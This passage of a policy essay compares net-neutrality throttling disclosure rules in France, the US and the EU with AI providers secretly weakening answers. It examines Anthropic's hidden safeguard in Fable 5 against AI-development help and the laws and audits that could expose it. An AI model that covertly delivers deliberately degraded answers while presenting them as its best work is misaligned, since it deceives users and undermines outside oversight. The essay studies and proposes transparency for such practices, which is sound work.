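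The corrections that Arcep describes came from other kinds of evidence. According to Arcep's *The State of the Internet in France* (2025), it began looking in 2017 into mobile contracts that restricted tethering (using a phone to connect another device) or limited where customers could use their SIM cards. The operators removed the clauses after Arcep intervened. In 2018, Arcep investigated why several popular services worked badly on the operator Free's network, and found that Free's connections to the rest of the internet might be part of the cause. Wehe can't detect congestion on those connections. User reports also alerted Arcep to a fault that affected access to email.

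Reports to Arcep, France's telecoms regulator, about net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all traffic equally, fell from 618 in 2018 to 108 in 2024 and 97 in 2025. Arcep attributes the decline to better compliance. Reports on all subjects rose from more than 57,000 in 2024 to more than 70,000 in 2025, so people had not stopped using its reporting site. But some may have lost interest in net neutrality, and subtler practices are harder for customers to recognise.

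BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues in a contribution to Arcep's 2025 report that some providers still give incomplete or misleading information about speed and traffic management. It blames this on regulators taking different approaches and some lacking resources. It points to a campaign that its German member started in 2024 against what the group calls widespread throttling by Deutsche Telekom.

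On 21 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would absorb the 2015 regulation. It would keep much of the ban but substantially change the transparency provisions, including how regulators report on compliance. The proposal was still under discussion when Arcep published its 2026 report. BEREC also planned to adopt guidance in late 2026 on network slicing, which lets a mobile operator run several services of different quality on the same equipment.

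### Disclosure without a ban

Critics of the American approach argue that a disclosure duty on its own legalises throttling. A provider that truthfully announces a 1.5 Mbps limit on video has satisfied the transparency rule, and the FTC can't accuse it of deception about the limit, so the notice protects the provider more than the customer. Arcep took a similar view in 2012, before the European ban, writing in a report that "competition and transparency alone are not enough" (quoted in Broadband Traffic Management, 2012).

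French experience supports this. In 2010, the regulator Arcep set out principles for a neutral internet without imposing a binding ban. Two years later, it found that blocking was becoming less common, but some mobile operators still blocked internet calls and file sharing. Mobile Europe's *French regulator to tell mobile operators to stop blocking IP services* reports that one operator restricted such services in five of its seven plans.

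The dispute over zero-rating is stronger evidence that disclosure may not be enough to end a practice. In a zero-rated plan, certain apps don't count towards the customer's data allowance. Some plans kept those apps running normally after the allowance ran out, while the provider slowed or blocked everything else. Operators had no reason to hide these offers, because the free data was a selling point. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that this unequal slowing broke the regulation, and in 2021 it ruled against zero-rating more generally. BEUC reports that operators largely withdrew the offers after these rulings, although customers had known about them for years.

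Supporters of disclosure can reply that some customers would accept lower-resolution video for a cheaper plan, and that a ban takes away that choice. This argument is reasonable where customers can easily switch to an unrestricted plan. It is weaker if most providers impose similar limits, and in 2018 Li and colleagues found limits on video at all four of the largest American mobile carriers.

Their results don't show that the end of the American ban caused those limits. They began collecting data in January 2018, about five months before the repeal took effect, and were already finding some throttling. A ban that nobody enforces may therefore achieve little. More encouragingly, the differences Molavi Kakhki and colleagues measured disappeared after the 2015 rules took effect. But the FCC introduced a ban and strengthened the transparency rule in the same order, so we can't tell from the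 timing which of them worked.

### What made a false statement provable

Comcast denied targeting any application, and AT&T sold "unlimited" data. Both claims were specific enough that someone could prove them wrong. A provider that says only that it "may manage traffic to improve performance" tells customers almost nothing, and no measurement could contradict it. Disclosure rules can therefore reward vagueness unless they specify what providers must state.

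Performance figures from different providers can be compared only if every provider calculates them the same way. One commenter on the American labels said that providers' figures were not comparable and asked the FCC to keep considering how to define "typical" performance. The FCC decided in 2026 that the existing rule was good enough.

Anthropic's statements about Claude also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Its June prediction of "minimal behavioral impact" set no limit on how much worse an answer could get. Its November claim that Fable 5.2 roughly matches Opus 5.5 in the restricted areas is easier to check, because an outsider could give both models the same kernel-writing tasks.

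The test also has to measure what the provider promised. An ordinary speed test can check the speed in a contract, and Wehe can check a claim that a provider treats video like other traffic. Neither would have helped much in examining the connections between Free and other networks, so Arcep needed its power to demand information from the company.

Finally, someone must be able to act on the result. The FCC had strong evidence against Comcast but lost in court because it lacked authority. The FTC had authority over AT&T but took five years to reach a settlement, partly because AT&T disputed that authority. European regulators have explicit powers to investigate, and national law must provide for penalties, but BEUC complains that some regulators lack the staff or money to use those powers.

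## What AI providers must disclose, and what they could

Neither the United States nor the European Union has an equivalent of the throttling rules that covers AI answers a provider secretly makes worse. Users have to rely on more general laws about deception, AI safety, consumer contracts and competition. The table gives the most likely legal position if the engineer asked Fable 5 about her stalled training program on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's only notice of the hidden safeguard was a passage in the system card.

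| Law | Did it require more notice than the system card gave? | Who would have received it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 (US) | Probably, in the form of a prominent general notice | Customers | Moderate |
| SB 53 (California) | Probably not | Nobody beyond readers of the card | Fairly high |
| AI Act (EU) | Possibly | Businesses that build on the model | Low |
| Digital content directive (EU) | Probably | Consumers, when they sign up | Moderate |
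| Digital Services Act (EU) | Probably not | Nobody | Moderate |
| Competition law (US and EU) | No | Nobody | High |

### Deception under American law

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which the FTC used against AT&T's "unlimited" plans, bans deceptive business practices. In a policy statement that it still applies, the FTC (1983) set three conditions for deception:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead.
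2. It would mislead a customer who acts reasonably.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the customer chooses or does.

A secretly weakened answer should meet the third condition, because the FTC regards information about performance and quality as likely to be material. The first two are harder to establish because Anthropic published the truth. The FTC considers the overall impression a company gives, and warns that fine print may not correct a misleading one. It would count against Anthropic that its launch announcement did not mention the AI development safeguard. In Anthropic's favour, the FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group by what that group knows, and programmers found the passage within an hour. The FTC also accepts that some omissions are lawful even if the missing information would have helped customers.

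The FTC has already applied section 5 to AI products. In comments to the agency, Sayyed (2026) lists cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado over misleading claims about how well their AI worked. Proving such a claim false is easier than proving that customers drew a false conclusion from a company's silence.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, would make the second kind of case easier. Chairman Andrew Ferguson presented it as a response to "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", but its reasoning also applies outside politics. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that AI companies sell their products as a way to get the best answer available, so customers reasonably expect one. The FTC cites data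 suggesting that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal is therefore probably deceiving its customers, whatever its motive.

A company could avoid liability by disclosing the practice, but the disclosure would have to be prominent, especially if customers would not expect the practice. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that a single notice may not be enough if later marketing suggests that the system always tries to give the best answer. A passage deep in the system card would probably not be prominent enough.

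Spencer Fane reports that, under the proposal, safeguards that block illegal content or prevent cyberattacks would not concern the FTC. It is unclear whether a provider could then present a deliberately weakened answer about cybersecurity as its best work, or could only refuse to answer.

Critics doubt that the FTC has the power to do any of this. EFF (2026) argues that the agency would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough, and that requiring disclaimers would make the problem worse. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers promise and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for a deception case.

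Both objections are weaker against a hidden safeguard than against alleged political bias. If a provider's own records show that it switched on software to make an answer less useful, the FTC doesn't have to decide which view of a disputed question is correct. It is also enough that customers reasonably believed the model they chose was meant to give useful answers, even if the provider never promised accuracy. But the proposal would only be guidance on how the FTC interprets existing law, and a court could disagree.

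### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law written specifically for advanced AI. Its main publication duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. A system card can serve as the report.

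Anthropic's June card named the restricted work and the hidden methods, so it probably satisfied this duty. The law doesn't require a notice with each answer or a measurement of the lost quality. If Anthropic had left the safeguard out of the card, it could have argued that giving worse help with a task doesn't restrict use of the model for that task. A court might reject that argument, but the law's wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

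Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A provider could withhold the details of a classifier but would usually have to disclose that it had withheld something. These duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and outsiders often have to estimate how many operations a model's training used.

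### European law

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document them and to give businesses that build products on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A safeguard that weakens answers on one subject is a limitation in the ordinary sense, so the maker of a coding tool based on Fable 5 could reasonably argue that Anthropic owed it a clear explanation. But the Act's list of required information includes intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements, and doesn't mention changes made while the model is answering. Ordinary users have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, but that right doesn't extend to knowing when it has given them a worse answer.

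Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories report to the European Commission's AI Office on serious risks and the safeguards against them, and publish a summary where necessary. The AI Office could therefore learn about a hidden safeguard without the people affected by it finding out.

Consumers have a better argument under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services. A paid assistant must match its description and perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect, given the provider's public statements. The provider can fall below the expected standard only if it specifically tells consumers about the difference and they expressly and separately accept it when they sign up. A passage in a system card meets neither condition. If a fault appears during a subscription, the provider generally has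 to prove that the service met the standard, which helps users because they can't inspect the provider's servers.

The consumer would still have to notice a fault, and a court would then have to decide whether weakening 0.03% of answers makes a service defective. The directive would not help the engineer if she used Fable 5 for her employer, because it protects consumers, not businesses.

The Digital Services Act is the best European model for a per-answer notice. When a platform restricts a user's post for breaking its rules, it must tell the user what kind of restriction it imposed, what facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which rule the post broke and how to challenge the decision. An AI provider could put all of this in a short message. But the duty covers services that store and restrict their users' content. Anthropic weakened its own answer, not the engineer's question,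 so the duty probably did not apply.

### Competition law

Competition law deals with unlawful harm to competition, so it would not normally require a notice. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, and even a monopolist rarely has to help a rival. EU law places more duties on dominant companies, and a dominant provider that gave rivals a worse service might need to justify it. A regulator would struggle to show that Anthropic was dominant, because OpenAI and Google sell comparable models. If the regulator did show dominance, secrecy might count against Anthropic as evidence that safety was not the real reason for the worse service.

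Restrictions that competitors agree on are legally riskier than those a provider imposes alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs say that the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions, but that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. If the leading companies agreed on which subjects to restrict, rivals could make a similar accusation, even if the companies announced the restrictions openly. Agreeing on a common format for notices would be less risky.

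### What companies tell users now

Anthropic now gives developers more information about individual refusals than any of these laws clearly requires. Anthropic's API guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that when a classifier blocks a request, the developer's software receives an ordinary response marked as a refusal. Most refusals include a code for the reason.

| Code | Restricted subject | Does Anthropic charge if it refuses before any output? |
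|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with cyberattacks | No |
| bio | Dangerous biological methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Copying the model's internal reasoning into the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Other prohibited uses | No |

Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger the cyber, frontier_llm and general_harms codes, and that beneficial life-science work can trigger bio. The engineer would probably receive frontier_llm. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for app users, lists distributed training infrastructure among the restricted tasks. The guide explains this code by citing the company's commercial terms, whereas the June system card emphasised the risk of speeding up AI development.

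Developers can have the API automatically send blocked requests to another, weaker model. The response then names the model that answered, marks where that model took over and includes the reason code. For about an hour after a switch, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model. Those responses still name the model but don't repeat the marker. If Fable 5 is blocked partway through a streamed answer, the response names Fable 5 first and the weaker model only later.

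A carelessly written app could therefore display the wrong name. All these notices go to software, so someone who uses Claude through another company's product sees only what that company chooses to show.

After a visible fallback in Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If she turns off automatic switching, the app instead pauses and lets her edit the message or choose another model. The classifiers check files, search results and the assistant's memory as well as the user's message, so text she didn't write can trigger a block.

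In June, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* told developers that a refusal before any output was free. Anthropic now charges for these refusals in three categories to discourage people from testing its safeguards at scale. Charging is a partial alternative to secrecy, because each probe costs money but honest users still get a notice. It protects less than secrecy might, since one paid refusal reveals as much as dozens of graded answers from a hidden safeguard. Innocent users also pay for both the refusal and the weaker model's answer, although Anthropic credits part of the extra cost.

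OpenAI's notices vary by product. Its API returns an error code when a cybersecurity request is blocked, but when ChatGPT's safety router switched models, OpenAI disclosed the replacement only if the user asked. OpenAI also publishes release notes when it changes the models in ChatGPT. In 2023 it added a "system fingerprint" to its API, a code that changes when OpenAI alters its servers in ways that could affect answers. Developers can use the code to detect a change, but not to find out what changed or whether the answers got worse.

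Google's Gemini API gives a reason when it blocks a request or cuts off an answer, with ratings for categories such as harassment and dangerous content. It also names the model version that responded. These signals cover blocking and model changes, but a provider could send the same signals with an answer it had secretly weakened.

### A disclosure scheme

The scheme below adapts the FCC's transparency rule for internet providers to AI. Items marked "Inference" follow from experience with throttling or from the difficulty of testing AI services, not from current practice or a published proposal.

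| Item | What the provider would disclose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted categories | Each restricted subject, with examples on both sides of the boundary | Existing practice at Anthropic, except for examples on both sides (inference) |
| Type of intervention | Whether it refuses, switches models, alters the prompt, steers the model, adds an adapter or limits training | Existing practice for refusals and fallbacks; Forethought proposes prominent disclosure of all conditional interventions |
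| Share of traffic affected | Shares of requests and customers, and the typical share of an affected customer's requests | Anthropic published the first two once; the rest is inference |
| Measured quality loss | Results on the same restricted tasks with and without the intervention | Inference |
| Error rate | The share of flagged requests that are harmless | Inference |
| Per-answer notice | The category, the intervention and the model that answered | Existing practice at Anthropic for refusals and fallbacks |
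| Change log | The date and nature of every change, with old versions kept | Partly existing practice; a complete log is inference |
| Appeal | A way to get a decision on a mistaken flag by a fixed deadline | Feedback forms exist; the deadline is inference |

For a limit built in during training, the only disclosures that would apply are the restricted categories, type of intervention, quality loss and change log. The provider doesn't flag individual requests, so it has no error rate to report and no decisions about them to reconsider.

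Providers should report how restrictions are distributed among customers, not just the total. For example, a provider could report that half of the affected customers had more than 5% of their requests flagged. A training infrastructure engineer would learn much more from this than from the 0.03% figure that Anthropic announced in June.

The provider can measure quality loss more easily than anyone else because it has the same model without the safeguard. Running about 200 tasks with and without the safeguard would usually be enough to detect the fall from 80% to 72% in the earlier example. A general benchmark score is a poor substitute because it mixes restricted and unrestricted subjects. The score can also depend on how testers count refusals. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the prompts Fable 5 refused, but dropped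 significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

Reviewers could estimate an error rate by examining a random sample of flagged requests. If 36% of 400 were harmless, the true share would probably be within about 5 percentage points of that figure. Reviewers would first have to agree on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic describes biology as one of the categories with the lowest false positive rates. But it also blocks a large fraction of biology questions that could have both harmful and beneficial uses, and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. Both can be true if Anthropic counts a flag as correct whenever the question is within the restricted subject, even if the person's purpose is harmless. A useful report would separate flagged questions outside the restricted subject from legitimate questions within it.

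Anthropic publishes parts of a change log, including the list of revisions in the Fable 5 system card. Its help page also dates an update of the biology classifier to 6 August 2026, so an auditor can compare answers from before and after the change. A complete log would keep figures such as the traffic estimates dropped from the revised card, so that people could compare them with actual traffic.

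The appeal process also needs to give users a decision, not just a feedback button. On its help page, Anthropic invites users to report mistaken blocks but doesn't promise them a decision. A developer whose legitimate work keeps triggering the same classifier needs someone to review the case and, if the block is mistaken, make an exception.

### Checking the disclosures

Reliable per-answer notices let outside testers distinguish refusals from genuine failures. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, the British government institute's testing software, records which model produced each answer. *Fallbacks* also warns that a refusal typically scores zero, which makes it look like a genuine failure.

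Notices don't help an auditor find interventions the provider left out. To find those, the auditor would ideally compare the public service with the same model without safeguards. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to give some independent evaluators free access to versions with the fewest safeguards. This access is meant for studying serious risks, but evaluators could also use it to measure how much worse a restricted model's answers are. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. Auditors with access to the servers could check whether the running software matched the disclosure, with attestation as additional evidence.

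An auditor who tests a system without the provider's permission risks being sued or losing their account. To check a safeguard against AI development, the auditor has to send requests that look like attempts to build a competing model, which the provider's terms may forbid. In 2024 the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. The EU code contains a similar promise for independent evaluators. A promise that covered quality audits would need to allow prompts on restricted subjects, perhaps on condition that the auditor doesn't use the answers to train a model.

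Employees might discover a hidden safeguard before any auditor does. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law protects people who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. An employee who found a secret program that made Claude write slower kernels would struggle to fit it into either category. If the company had made the public pledge that Forethought proposes, the employee could report that the company broke it, but might not be legally protected for doing so.

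Penalties for false statements are also limited. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about large developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't generally cover false claims about answer quality. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced it from $10 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for breaches of the AI Act. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to obtain refunds.

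Customers can also sue. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* describes a proposed class action by subscribers who accuse Anthropic of overstating how much they could use Claude. The company had advertised plans with five and 20 times the usage of a cheaper one, which gave the plaintiffs specific numbers to challenge.

Liability for specific claims could discourage providers from publishing numbers. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that admits to a 36% error rate gives journalists and lawyers something to use against it, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids the problem. A law requiring every large provider to disclose such figures would reduce this disadvantage, especially if it punished false figures but not honest, unflattering ones.

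### Cost, security and too many notices

Per-answer notices should be cheap for a large provider, as Anthropic's quick reversal in June suggests. Measuring quality loss and reviewing flagged requests would cost more, since people have to choose tasks and check examples for every category. This is a modest addition for a company that already runs hundreds of evaluations before a release, but a small company might find it difficult. Regulators could ask small companies only for the list of restrictions, the notices and the change log.

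Businesses that build on a model would also have to pass the provider's notices on to their own users, and those that combine several models in one product might receive notices in several formats. A shared format would reduce this work.

The security objection is more serious, because detailed information about a safeguard can help people avoid it. The scheme lets a provider keep the workings of its classifier secret. If fully disclosing a category would also be dangerous, the provider could describe it in general terms and give a regulator the details. SB 53's rule on redactions would be useful here, because readers would know that the provider had withheld something and why.

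People could still use the notices to probe the safeguard. A provider could make this harder by using broad categories, charging for refused requests or limiting repeated attempts.

How often people see notices depends on how often their work triggers a safeguard. If a safeguard affected 0.03% of requests, someone who sends 100 a day would see a notice about every 33 days, too rarely to be much of a nuisance. If it affected 30% of their requests, they would see 30 notices a day, and most people would soon stop reading them.

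A provider could show a full explanation the first time and a small permanent label after that. Anthropic already does something similar by keeping the conversation on the weaker model and showing its name. The provider could also list all affected answers on one page, so the engineer could check them after a diagnosis turned out to be wrong.
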